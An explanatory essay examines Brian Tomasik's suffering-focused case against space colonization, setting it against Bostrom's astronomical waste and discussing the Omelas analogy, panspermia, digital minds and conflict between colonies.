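# Brian Tomasik on Space Colonization, Omelas and Whether Expansion Is Good

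## Tomasik's values and the case for expansion he answers

Brian Tomasik is an essayist who writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, and in 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing long-term suffering, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a group of essays begun in 2011, he argues that space colonization would probably cause more suffering than it prevents. Space colonization here means the spread of humans, their descendants or their machines beyond Earth, eventually across many star systems.

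The main essay is Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), last revised in July 2019. *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013) compares a mostly happy future with the city in Ursula Le Guin's short story, where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014) discusses the animals that settlers might spread to other planets or simulate on computers. These dates are only a rough guide to when he held the views in each essay, because he edits his pages constantly, as he explains in the *history of this website* on Essays on Reducing Suffering. The 2013 Omelas essay, for example, contains a remark about his views in 2022. He also doesn't always agree with what he wrote a few years or even a few months earlier.

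### Bostrom's astronomical waste

People who want humanity to fill the universe often point to the lives that would otherwise never be lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate their number in *Astronomical Waste*.

Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which holds roughly 10¹³ stars. A civilization with very advanced technology might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ per second, or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, Bostrom also gave a smaller estimate based on 10 billion biological humans around each star. That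 makes 10²³ people in all, and a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom thought this argument favored safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing anyone does today is likely to move the date of colonization by more than years or decades, whereas failing to colonize at all would lose all the value colonization could create. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. For a classical utilitarian, who holds that the right act maximizes happiness minus suffering, with both measured on the same scale, reducing that risk is priority "number one, two, three and four".

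The argument depends on the lives being worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that typical lives today are worth living, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide the minimum conditions for a decent life. That seems fair for the typical life, but at this scale even rare exceptions are numerous. If one life in a billion went horribly wrong, there would still be 10²⁹ horrible lives per century. A classical utilitarian can accept this because the good lives far outweigh the bad ones, but Tomasik can't.

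Bostrom also needs the absence of happy people to count as a loss, and he worked out himself what happens without that premise. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will come to exist. Sudden extinction would then cost each of the six billion people alive in 2003 about 40 years of life. That is a terrible thing, but Bostrom put it in the same ballpark as poverty and disease, and it no longer crowds out every other aim. (He added that even a 1% chance of people alive today surviving to enjoy a settled universe would push the stakes back up, and would give the person-affecting utilitarian a reason to hurry after all.)

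*Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, makes a separate criticism that is not specifically about suffering. It argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but finds no adequate reason to expect this. If the futures in which humanity survives vary a lot in quality, then work on improving them competes with work on survival, even for an optimist.

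### What Tomasik cares about

Before 2006, Tomasik was an ordinary utilitarian who thought that creating happy beings was a moral priority, according to his account on Essays on Reducing Suffering. He changed his mind that year, partly because of the writings of David Pearce, author of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, and partly because of a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. His position since then belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The strictest of these is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Weaker versions give happiness some small weight.

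In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik describes his altruistic values as a "moral parliament", in which several incompatible values each get a share of the seats or, more practically, of a person's time and money. Negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering gets 90%. The other 10% goes to whatever else agents care about, including happiness, love, knowledge and even paperclips, so he is not a pure negative utilitarian. He gives friendship some weight because others want it, and would do the same for stranger wants. He is 98% confident that there are no objective moral facts, so the shares describe how much he cares about each thing, not how likely each theory is to be true. They also cover only his altruistic values. Judging by his actual choices, he says, a significant part of the whole parliament is selfish.

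Tomasik leans toward a threshold view, on which small everyday pains don't really count but some extreme pains are so bad that no amount of pleasure can outweigh them. His usual example is the brazen bull, a hollow bronze statue in which the victim roasts alive. Pains above the threshold can still be compared with one another, so preventing two such deaths is better than preventing one.

This is harder to defend than it may look. Tomasik (2013), in *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, sets out three claims that he finds attractive and that can't all be true:

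- Enough happiness can outweigh a small pain, such as mild nausea.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
- No number of days in heaven could make up for a day in hell.

If a day in hell is only finitely many times worse than nausea, and enough happiness outweighs any amount of nausea, then enough happiness outweighs a day in hell. These two premises conflict with the claim that no amount of happiness outweighs a day in hell, so one of the three must be rejected. Rejecting the premise about nausea leads to pure negative utilitarianism, and rejecting the premise that hell is only finitely worse leads to the threshold view. Rejecting the claim about hell leads to "negative-leaning" utilitarianism, which counts happiness but gives it far less weight than suffering. Tomasik wrote that he didn't know which to reject.

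Tomasik's own example shows the difficulty with a threshold. Take one day of burning at 1,000°C, then ten days at 999°C, then a hundred at 998°C, and so on. Each step seems worse overall than the one before, yet the series ends in mere discomfort. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to pick a point in the series where a tiny change in intensity makes an infinite difference, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that this is a very strange discontinuity. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, suggests basing the threshold on consent. Suffering crosses it when the sufferer, in that moment, would press a stop button even if that meant losing every future reward.

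That answer is better than it first appears, because it gives the break a natural location. But a person pricked with a pin for nothing in return will press stop too. And a person in intense enough bliss might accept any amount of later torment to prolong it, so deferring to people's judgment in the moment could also support the opposite view, that pleasure takes priority over suffering. Tomasik grants the parallel. He sides with the person being tortured on intuition and doesn't claim to have a further argument.

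Tomasik's opinion of happiness has changed more than his opinion of suffering. In an appendix to *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he reports that in 2013 he stopped giving happiness any intrinsic value. He then valued it only when it reduced suffering and, a little, because other people want it. By 2022 he had gone back to giving it "a tiny bit" of intrinsic value, but he still held that even vast quantities of intense happiness can't outweigh extreme suffering.

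### Why an empty universe deprives nobody

Bostrom counts 10²⁹ lives lost for every second of delay in colonizing space. Tomasik thinks nobody has lost anything, because people who never exist "aren't sad that they don't exist." One could object that they would have been glad if someone had created them. He answers with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that wants only more paperclips. Such agents would be glad of a universe full of paperclips, but he doesn't find it urgent to create one for them.

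I̶t is true that nonexistence has no victim.

But a classical utilitarian claims that a world with more happiness is better, whether or not anyone would have missed that happiness. She doesn't claim that failing to create a happy person has a victim. A person who is never created also feels no relief at having escaped torture. So the argument can't rest on the absence of a victim alone. It also needs the judgment that preventing a tortured person's existence is called for in a way that creating a happy person is not.

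Tomasik tests that judgment by imagining a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones. The torture and the bliss are about equally intense, and whoever presses the button can do nothing afterwards to help the tortured mind. He thinks it obvious that one shouldn't press it, and guesses, without survey evidence, that at least half of people would agree. Some might refuse only because the arrangement is unfair to the one who suffers, so he also considers a version in which a single person alternates between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He doesn't find this much better, because the coming bliss is no compensation during the hour of torture. He concedes at the end of the essay that there is no right answer, only differing intuitions.

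### Total suffering and the balance of happiness

Someone with Tomasik's values wants to know whether colonization adds to total suffering, meaning that it causes more suffering than it prevents, with happiness left out of the count. A classical utilitarian wants to know whether the future will hold more suffering than happiness. People use the phrase "net suffering" for both, and the answers can point in opposite directions. Some invented numbers make this plain:

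| Future | Suffering | Happiness | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Humanity settles the galaxy | 1,000 | 50,000 | +49,000 |
| Humanity shrinks to a miserable remnant | 4 | 1 | −3 |

Settling the galaxy has by far the best balance of happiness over suffering, but a hundred times the suffering of staying home. The remnant has the worst balance and the least suffering. A classical utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian would rank these three futures in opposite orders, even if they agreed on all the facts.

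A real case of the confusion involves Pablo Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's and a classical utilitarian. In 2015 Stafforini copied Tomasik's table of beliefs, deleted the answers and filled in his own before looking at the originals. Tomasik had put the claim "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens" at 71%, while Stafforini put it at 1% in *My beliefs*.

Stafforini was puzzled by this apparently enormous disagreement about the future. He had read the line as a claim about the balance of suffering and happiness, and he thought a preponderance of suffering unlikely because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness. He then wondered whether Tomasik had meant only that there would be more suffering than before colonization, which he gave a 99% probability. On this reading Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, was more confident than Tomasik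 that suffering would grow. Part of the remaining gap arises because Stafforini compared the future with the amount of suffering before colonization, while Tomasik also credits colonization with any suffering it would prevent elsewhere in the universe.

Tomasik later admitted that he had worded the line poorly, and changed it to ask whether colonization "will cause more suffering than it prevents". He gives that version 72%, and describes most of the numbers in the table as quick intuitive guesses. Stafforini's figures of 1% and 99% deserve even less weight, because he said that both were unstable and that he no longer endorsed them. In *My beliefs, updated*, from November 2020, he gave the original wording 10%.

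Tomasik is less pessimistic about the balance of happiness and suffering than his reputation might suggest. He has put the chance that colonization would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly under 50%. He worries about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) credits him with essentially coining the term, and gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This event counts as an s-risk even though happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones ten billion to one.

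Whether such a future is worth having depends on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering. The Center calls this a normative exchange rate. Its rule is that making a future more likely is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that person's rate. A classical utilitarian's rate is 1:1, and the Center agrees that the expected ratio is probably higher. In 2013 Tomasik guessed that the ratio was between 1:1 and 10:1, and was sure that it was no higher than 1,000:1. Even on the mildest of his three versions of negative utilitarianism, he would want more than 1,000,000:1, so he would reject the future even if the ratio were a thousand times his upper limit. On the threshold view, no ratio would be high enough.

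## The comparison with Omelas

Most people don't weigh happiness against suffering the way Tomasik does, so in *Omelas and Space Colonization* he starts from Ursula Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a short story that many readers already find disturbing.

Le Guin's story is set in Omelas, a city by the sea, on the first morning of its summer festival. Its people have no king, no soldiers and no guilt, and Le Guin invites readers to add whatever they think a happy city needs. In a basement, a child of nearly ten sits in a locked closet, naked, half-starved and covered in sores. Everyone in Omelas knows about the child and knows that their happiness depends on its misery. If anyone cleaned it, fed it and brought it into the sunlight, the city's prosperity would end that hour. Nobody may even speak a kind word to it. Most of the young people who see the child go home in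 tears or rage, and over weeks or years they come to accept the terms, partly by telling themselves that it is too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few people walk out of the city alone and never come back, leaving the child where it is.

### Two arguments

Tomasik has one argument for people who think Omelas is wrong and another for people who think it is acceptable. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument for people who reject Omelas goes roughly like this:

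1. It is wrong to secure a paradise at the price of someone's abject misery.
2. Settling space carries a risk of abject misery that nobody can remove, however well most of the settlers live.
3. Accepting that risk is morally like accepting the child's misery.
4. So people who reject Omelas should reconsider their support for space colonization.

The argument for people who accept Omelas is about quantities:

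1. Omelas is acceptable because it has so much happiness and so little suffering.
2. A real future in space would have far more suffering for each unit of happiness, and might even have more suffering than happiness.
3. So people who accept Omelas should at least have doubts about space colonization.

Tomasik worries that people lose sight of what is at stake when the numbers are large, so he also describes one victim, a 16-year-old girl in Turkey whose relatives buried her alive for talking to boys. Soil in her lungs and stomach indicated that she had been conscious. He asks readers to imagine being her, and denies that anyone else's enjoyment makes up for what she went through. He grants that space settlers wouldn't be burying people alive, but he expects astronomically more experiences at least this bad, even in many humane futures. He asks why someone who wouldn't cause such suffering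 to bring happy people into existence would "set the stage for natural and social forces" to cause it.

One answer is that many people think doing harm is worse than letting it happen. The same problem affects Tomasik's example of the 1.4 million pigs buried alive in South Korea in 2011. He asks whether you would bury the pigs yourself to create new happy individuals, and says the outcome is the same as spending money on creating happy lives when you could have prevented such burials. The outcomes may match, but readers' horror at the first choice could come entirely from having to bury the pigs themselves.

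### Which objections to Omelas apply to space

Some readers get over their initial horror at Omelas by considering how much joy the city contains. Tomasik reacted this way when he read the story in 2006. These readers don't think Omelas is wrong, so only the argument about quantities can persuade them.

Others object that it is unfair for one child to suffer for everyone else's benefit. They could accept a city in which everyone suffered a little for their own greater joy. Whether this objection applies to space colonization depends on who suffers. It would not apply if every settler had a few terrible days in a long and happy life, however many terrible days that made in total, but it would apply fully if the suffering fell on animals or digital workers who got none of the benefits. In an intermediate case, everyone would have the same small chance of a horrible life, which some people would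 call a fair lottery. Tomasik is therefore too quick to say that rejecting Omelas has important implications for colonization "regardless of why" someone rejects it.

The view that no amount of joy can outweigh abject misery does carry over to space colonization, because it doesn't depend on how the suffering is distributed. This reading of Omelas is the closest to Tomasik's own values. He doesn't think equality is important, and he agrees with Toby Ord that people shouldn't confuse negative-utilitarian intuitions with egalitarian ones. Omelas makes them easy to confuse because the child's treatment is miserable, unfair and deliberately cruel. A reader's disgust is therefore weak evidence that she objects only to the misery.

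Tomasik leaves out the Kantian reading, which many philosophers would reach for first. Spencer Case, in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, points out that Immanuel Kant would condemn the bargain because it treats the child as a mere instrument. The citizens need the child to suffer, whereas settlers would gain nothing from the pain of an animal starving on a planet they had seeded with life. Case also raises a challenge for Kant: it seems right to distribute an effective vaccine even when we can predict that a few people will react badly. A Kantian could answer that the vaccine doesn't work *by* harming those few, and the same answer would cover the accidental victims of colonization. It wouldn't cover suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger computer system that themselves suffer while doing useful work, because a civilization that ran on them would be using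 its victims much as Omelas uses the child.

The vaccine comparison also has limits, because people who react badly to a vaccine took it partly to protect themselves, whereas the starving animal could never have benefited from the settlers' paradise.

The child in Le Guin's story remembers sunlight and its mother's voice, so the citizens took away a life it already had, whereas most victims of colonization would never have existed without it. That makes Omelas look worse than colonization. But colonization looks worse in another respect, because freeing the child would ruin the lives of thousands of living people, while declining to settle space wouldn't destroy any existing happiness. So someone could consistently leave the bargain in place in Omelas and still refuse to found a second city on the same terms.

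### Certain misery and probable misery

The child's suffering is certain, and Omelas can't exist without it. Future suffering in space is only probable, and an advanced civilization might abolish it. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without it, just as colonizers can't get rid of the probability of massive suffering.

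Tomasik also compares people who push humanity toward space to the God of process theology, who has limited power and can only nudge the world in better directions. The theologian David Ray Griffin holds this God responsible for having "urged the creation forward" to states in which beings could suffer intensely. Tomasik thinks people who promote space colonization are responsible in the same way.

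This answers the point about intentions, but the citizens of Omelas also have no alternative, and settlers might have one. How much that matters depends on the kind of risk. If each of the 10³⁸ lives per century in Bostrom's estimate has an independent one in 10³⁰ chance of being hellish, we should expect 100 million hellish lives per century, and the chance of having none is practically zero. In this case "probable" is as good as certain, and Tomasik's reply works. But if there is instead a 90% chance of a civilization that abolishes suffering everywhere and a 10% chance of one that spreads it everywhere, the expected number of victims is far higher, yet most likely there won't be any. Tomasik would find this gamble much worse, but a person who objects to Omelas because somebody *has* to suffer might find it better.

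Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, defended the possibility of a future with no victims in the comments on lukeprog's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013). Adriano Mannino, whom Tomasik thanks for inspiring part of the Omelas essay, had written that a growing population would inevitably include miserable lives, probably in astronomical numbers. Wei Dai asked why this was inevitable, since a superintelligent singleton, a single agent able to control how the future develops, could guarantee a minimum standard of living for everyone ever born or created. Wei Dai added that colonization could be hugely valuable even without population growth, because it would let existing people keep living after the solar system's usable energy had run out.

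Mannino agreed that a singleton could do this, but answered that nobody can guarantee that one will arise or that it would be friendly. He had meant that expansion produces an astronomical number of tortured lives *in expectation*. Wei Dai replied that the word "inevitable" had caused the confusion.

Mannino's answer seems correct, but it weakens the analogy considerably. Omelas cannot exist without the suffering child, whereas a future without such a victim is at least possible, so the disagreement becomes one about how likely that future is. Someone worried about expansion may therefore do better to make a friendly singleton more likely than to oppose expansion. But the singleton's guarantee for "everyone" would protect only those it thinks count. If it overlooked wild animals or simulated minds, most of the victims could be left out.

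### Does the argument condemn having children?

No parent can be sure their child won't suffer terribly. If creating minds that carry this risk is wrong, then ordinary parents seem to do wrong too. Tomasik comes close to accepting this in an appendix, where he says that Buddhists hoping to escape the cycle of rebirth overlooked the easiest way out, which is to stop creating new beings. He applies this idea to post-human colonization and doesn't discuss whether people today should have children.

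The fairness objection to Omelas doesn't apply to having children, because the child who bears the risks of life also gets its benefits. Having children is harder to exempt if no joy can outweigh extreme suffering. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that most animals lack the psychological unity of persons, so an animal's pleasure at one time can't make up for its pain at another, and it would be better for such animals never to exist. His argument allows for human lives in which later happiness does make up for suffering. But Tomasik says that other "person-moments" of enjoyment don't compensate for the buried girl's suffering, so he can't use Belshaw's exemption for humans.

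Tomasik says that missing pleasure is no problem in an empty universe, because nobody exists to miss it. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* gives the same reply, which is common in suffering-focused views. The reply makes ordinary procreation harder to justify, because each birth then risks serious harm to the child with no benefit to offset it.

A consistent defender of Tomasik's argument would have to consider a birth's effects on everyone else, including the parents who want a child and any suffering the child later prevents. Those effects could justify many births, just as preventing enough suffering elsewhere could, in principle, justify colonization. People who find parenthood obviously permissible can more simply reject the idea that an unavoidable risk of terrible suffering is enough to make creating someone wrong.

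### How the future compares with Omelas

The argument for people who accept Omelas depends on numbers. Le Guin writes of the happiness of thousands, so suppose Omelas has 10,000 happy citizens and the child's misery counts as much as the happiness of 100 of them. Happiness then outweighs suffering by 100 to 1.

Tomasik's figures for the real future are lower. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter cited him as saying that, at ordinary exchange rates, expected happiness is 2 to 50 times expected suffering. Tomasik said these bounds seemed reasonable but called the ordinary rates "insane", since they mean roughly accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. So he is probably right that Omelas is better than the future we should expect. A classical utilitarian can agree and still support colonization, because she requires only that happiness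 exceed suffering.

For everyone else, the result depends on how heavily they weight suffering. Call expected suffering 1 unit and expected happiness *r* units, both measured at ordinary rates. Someone who weights suffering *k* times as heavily as most people do will value the future at *r* − *k*, which is negative whenever *k* is larger than *r*:

| Expected happiness per unit of suffering (*r*) | Value if *k* = 1 | Value if *k* = 10 | Value if *k* = 20 |
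|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | +9 | 0 | −10 |
| 50 | +49 | +40 | +30 |

At a ratio of 10, the future is bad by the standards of anyone who weights suffering more than 10 times as heavily as most people do. If most people would accept a minute of torture in exchange for one good week, that means anyone who would require more than ten good weeks. This position isn't fanatical, so Tomasik's argument is relevant to many people who would never call themselves negative utilitarians.

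However, the calculation applies the extra weight to all suffering, including headaches. A person might instead give extra weight only to extreme suffering. If that makes up a tenth of the total and *r* is 10, she would have to weight it more than 91 times as heavily as most people do for the future to be negative.

The ordinary rate is also unclear. Mannino suspected that people's rates are closer to Tomasik's when they clearly see themselves as acting altruistically. A commenter objected that people don't favor euthanasia for a pet with a painful but treatable injury, and don't consider one case of torture worse than many deaths. These examples are fair, but they concern beings that already exist. The abstract of *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* is more relevant because it describes a 2022 study in which most people weighed happiness and suffering asymmetrically when judging whole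 populations. According to the abstract, applying this asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report makes the world's total negative. If most people judge populations this way, the ratio of 2 to 50 may be too generous even at ordinary rates.

Tomasik's other estimate, a slightly under 50% chance that suffering would exceed happiness, at first seems much gloomier. He starts near 50% because it's unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. Happiness could exceed suffering if moral concern were broad, or if people were equal enough to look after their own interests. But a powerful few might oppress everyone else, or most sentient beings might be ignored, as animals largely are today.

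The two estimates are compatible. For example, two futures might be equally likely, one with 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the other with 290 of happiness and 10 of suffering. There is then a 50% chance that suffering exceeds happiness, but expected happiness is 150 and expected suffering is 15, a ratio of 10 to 1. Tomasik thinks that a few unlikely but extreme futures may dominate the expected value, and that the very good ones are plausibly more likely than the very bad ones. So a classical utilitarian who accepts his numbers has reason to worry about colonization, but not to oppose it.

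### Engineered pleasure and the present world

Human experience might be a poor guide to these ratios. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) considered computing hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium"), or as much pain ("dolorium"). By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient. The pain of a deadly injury may be greater than the pleasure of an orgasm, but he attributed this to evolution, because death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it. Designed minds wouldn't need to have that imbalance.

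If Shulman is right, a civilization that put 1,000 joules into hedonium for every joule that went into pain would have a ratio of pleasure to pain of at least 1,000 to 1, far better than the invented figure for Omelas above.

Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has defined the units. He compares the question to asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride. He also points out that equal efficiency wouldn't imply equal intensity, since the hardware might produce a large total of mild pleasures. Hardware for pain might also, he notes, be cheaper or easier to build. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, asks what justifies assuming symmetry. He adds that if very intense suffering helped animals compete in the past, it might also help designed beings in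 a competitive future.

Equal efficiency is still a reasonable first guess for anyone who thinks pleasure and pain share a common scale. But it only describes what someone could build. The ratio of pleasure to pain in a real future depends on how much of each its inhabitants produce, and few people today spend their resources on maximizing pleasure per joule.

*Far From Omelas* (Vinding, 2022) argues that the world is already far worse than Le Guin's city. Millions of children die each year from preventable causes, billions of land animals suffer in factory farms, people kill trillions of aquatic animals, and suffering in the wild exceeds all of this. In Omelas, one child's misery at least sustains everyone else's happiness, whereas most of this suffering serves no greater good. Vinding concludes that anyone who would walk away from Omelas can't defend spreading a similar condition beyond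 Earth.

Because the suffering serves no greater good, people could end much of it without giving up a paradise, which is also a reason for some hope. They could close the factory farms tomorrow without ruining any city. But so far they have kept them open, even though they have far less to lose than the citizens of Omelas had.

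## Whether settling space would add to suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents, close to the 72% in his table of beliefs. Like most of the numbers in that table, the estimate is an intuitive guess. It leaves out happiness and any bargain that people like him might strike with supporters of colonization.

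Tomasik puts the chance that settling space would add to suffering at 70% rather than higher because settlers might also prevent suffering beyond Earth, for example by helping animals on other planets or by arriving before crueler colonizers. For most of the ways colonization could cause suffering, he looks for a way it could prevent some. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, thinks it is in a sense trivial that colonization will increase suffering, because there will be far more beings capable of suffering and hardly any life is free of it. He doesn't count this increase as a catastrophe in itself, reserving that word for futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been.

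### Animals on other planets

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and climate until life from Earth can survive there. Directed panspermia means deliberately seeding lifeless planets with microbes, which would then evolve. Both ideas have supporters. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik discusses Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the amount of life in the future and measures it in kilogram-years, the mass of living things multiplied by how long it lasts. Mautner adds that quality of life matters too, but his measure counts a kilogram of starving animals the same as a kilogram of healthy ones.

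Settlers could instead relieve the suffering of any animals that already live on other planets. David Pearce calls such expeditions "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that they would prevent as much suffering as settlers would cause by spreading animals. Nobody has found alien life, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria and plants, whereas we know that animals from Earth can suffer. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might not want to pay for the missions. A capsule of microbes is also far easier to send than a probe that must find and help suffering animals.

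Seeded planets might also never develop life beyond bacteria, which would make panspermia less worrying. But Tomasik suspects that the hardest step toward intelligent life is the first, from chemicals to living cells, which seeding would skip. If he is right, few planets have animals that humans could rescue, and seeding could lead to animals evolving on many others.

Gary O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a mission that led to sentient animals would probably do more harm than good. Natural selection makes suffering common among wild animals on Earth, he says, so we can predict that suffering would prevail on a seeded planet too. His second argument, which doesn't depend on adding up consequences, is that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, and the senders of a panspermia mission couldn't fulfill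 those duties because they would be dead billions of years before the first animal evolved. This argument avoids the difficulty that Tomasik's has with ordinary parenthood, because parents can usually look after their child.

The ethicist Asher Soryl and the futurist Anders Sandberg are more cautious. *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg 2025) compares two moral views that they place at opposite extremes. Biocentrism values life in itself and favors seeding other worlds with life, while welfarism considers only how well beings fare and could condemn it. Sandberg writes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that he and Soryl lean toward different sides. They agree on a temporary moratorium because nobody can yet predict the results, a mission might be irreversible, and no international body coordinates the technology. A mission could also be cheap, since they think a one-kilogram container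 of freeze-dried spores would be enough. Sandberg expects small countries and rich individuals to be able to afford a mission soon.

Biocentrists, who value life for its own sake, would lose something by waiting to settle space. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reports an estimate that the expansion of the universe carries three galaxies a year out of our reach, along with about a billion potentially habitable planets. But billions of galaxies are still within reach, and we would lose only 300 of them during a century of further study. That seems a small loss for avoiding a possible disaster, even to a biocentrist. Centauri Dreams questions the worry about suffering, because all life involves suffering and we still choose to live. Most animals never get to make that choice, though, and many die soon after birth.

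Tomasik thinks terraforming may not matter much, because it would take at least thousands of years and he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Forecasts are now far shorter, and some leading AI developers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, within years. If they are even roughly right, machines that need no air or soil could spread through space long before Mars was terraformed. That supports Tomasik's view that digital minds matter more than terraformed planets, provided that digital minds can suffer.

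### Minds in computers

A sentient simulation is a computer simulation detailed enough that the beings in it have experiences. Tomasik suggests many reasons to run one. Biologists might simulate evolution to study it, and nature lovers might want a virtual forest with realistic animals. Players of future video games might fight monsters as sentient as today's animals. An AI preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of possible battles, much as a chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the simulated fighters could suffer even if no war happened.

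Tomasik has a similar worry about suffering subroutines, which are learning algorithms that might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. If they were useful, a civilization might run them on a vast scale for profit or power.

Aliens may already be running such programs, in which case human settlers could try to persuade them to be more humane. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilization, though he admits that people naturally prefer the morals they grew up with. Humans might also run more sentient simulations than aliens would, because they would tend to simulate creatures like themselves. He also considers it speculative that humans could get aliens to redesign their subroutines. Our descendants could cause the harms with enough computers, whether or not aliens exist, but all of these benefits require aliens who are willing to listen.

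Gottlieb gives a reason to expect fewer harms, arguing that much of the suffering people cause is a by-product of getting what they want cheaply. Meat eaters want the taste, not the animals' suffering, and would accept lab-grown meat if it were as good. Since raising cows in a space colony is impractical, colonization might even speed up the switch. People could likewise replace suffering subroutines if a painless program did the job equally well. But if pain made the program more efficient, its owners would have to sacrifice some efficiency to remove it, and Tomasik expects many of them to refuse.

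### The energy of a star

Tomasik's strongest general argument is that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off, so settlers who captured more of that energy could run vastly more minds than the planet ever supported. He therefore expects settlement to increase total suffering, even if every planet within reach has suffering wild animals and the settlers are committed to helping them.

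Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that captured 1% of the Sun's output would have more than 20 million times as much energy as reaches Earth. If settlers ended all animal suffering on a planet like ours and then built these machines around its star, total suffering would still rise unless the machines produced less than one twenty-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the animals had.

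This argument assumes that machines can suffer. Tomasik judges whether a system is conscious mainly by what it does, not what it is made of, so he accepts that computers could in principle be conscious. Someone who thinks that only living brains can feel would reject the argument. If there were only a 1% chance that machines could suffer, but they would then suffer as much per unit of energy as animals do, the expected suffering would still be 200,000 times that of the planet's animals. But there would also be a 99% chance that the machines added no suffering. Tomasik's 70% is the chance that suffering increases, regardless of the size of the increase, so he has to think that sentient machines are fairly likely.

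The argument also assumes that a fair amount of the computation involves suffering. Most of it might be non-sentient work such as navigation and accounting. A civilization that helped insects on distant planets would presumably also check its own programs for suffering, so in the case Tomasik describes, those programs might be unusually unlikely to suffer. His argument works better for an ordinary civilization that neither helps insects nor checks its programs. Such a civilization would have little reason to keep suffering below one twenty-millionth of the natural level, unless most of its computing wasn't sentient.

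### Discoveries nobody expects

The largest effects may come from future discoveries in physics, neuroscience or philosophy. Tomasik expects that most of them could increase suffering as well as reduce it. For example, if people found an enormous new source of computing power, he thinks most people would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

Tomasik makes an exception for the very strange possibility that some ordinary physical processes, outside any brain or computer, count as suffering. He thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to believe that large parts of the universe contain such suffering. An advanced civilization might be able to change those processes, and most people would presumably agree to this if it took few resources. In that case, spreading through space could prevent far more suffering than wild animals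 have ever experienced. But a civilization that rearranged matter for its own purposes could just as easily create more of these processes before anyone recognized the harm, so even this possibility doesn't clearly favor colonization.

### War between colonies

Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, thinks space colonies would endanger each other. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres concludes that colonization could make humanity's annihilation more likely. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the academic version of Torres's argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Hobbes thought that people would fight over resources, safety and reputation unless a powerful state kept the peace. Torres argues that no state could do this across interstellar distances, that the colonists would evolve into different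 species that might not understand each other, and that they might build weapons too destructive for deterrence to work. Torres therefore considers any delay in colonization "immensely desirable".

Gottlieb estimates from historical empires that a government could control a region reaching about six light-months from its center, but the nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. However, those empires consisted of people, who change their minds. In *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, Tomasik points out that programmers could design computer minds to obey orders and use error correction to stop them from changing. A civilization of such minds might remain united over much greater distances. That would reduce the risk of war, but a civilization that started out with cruel or indifferent values would keep them.

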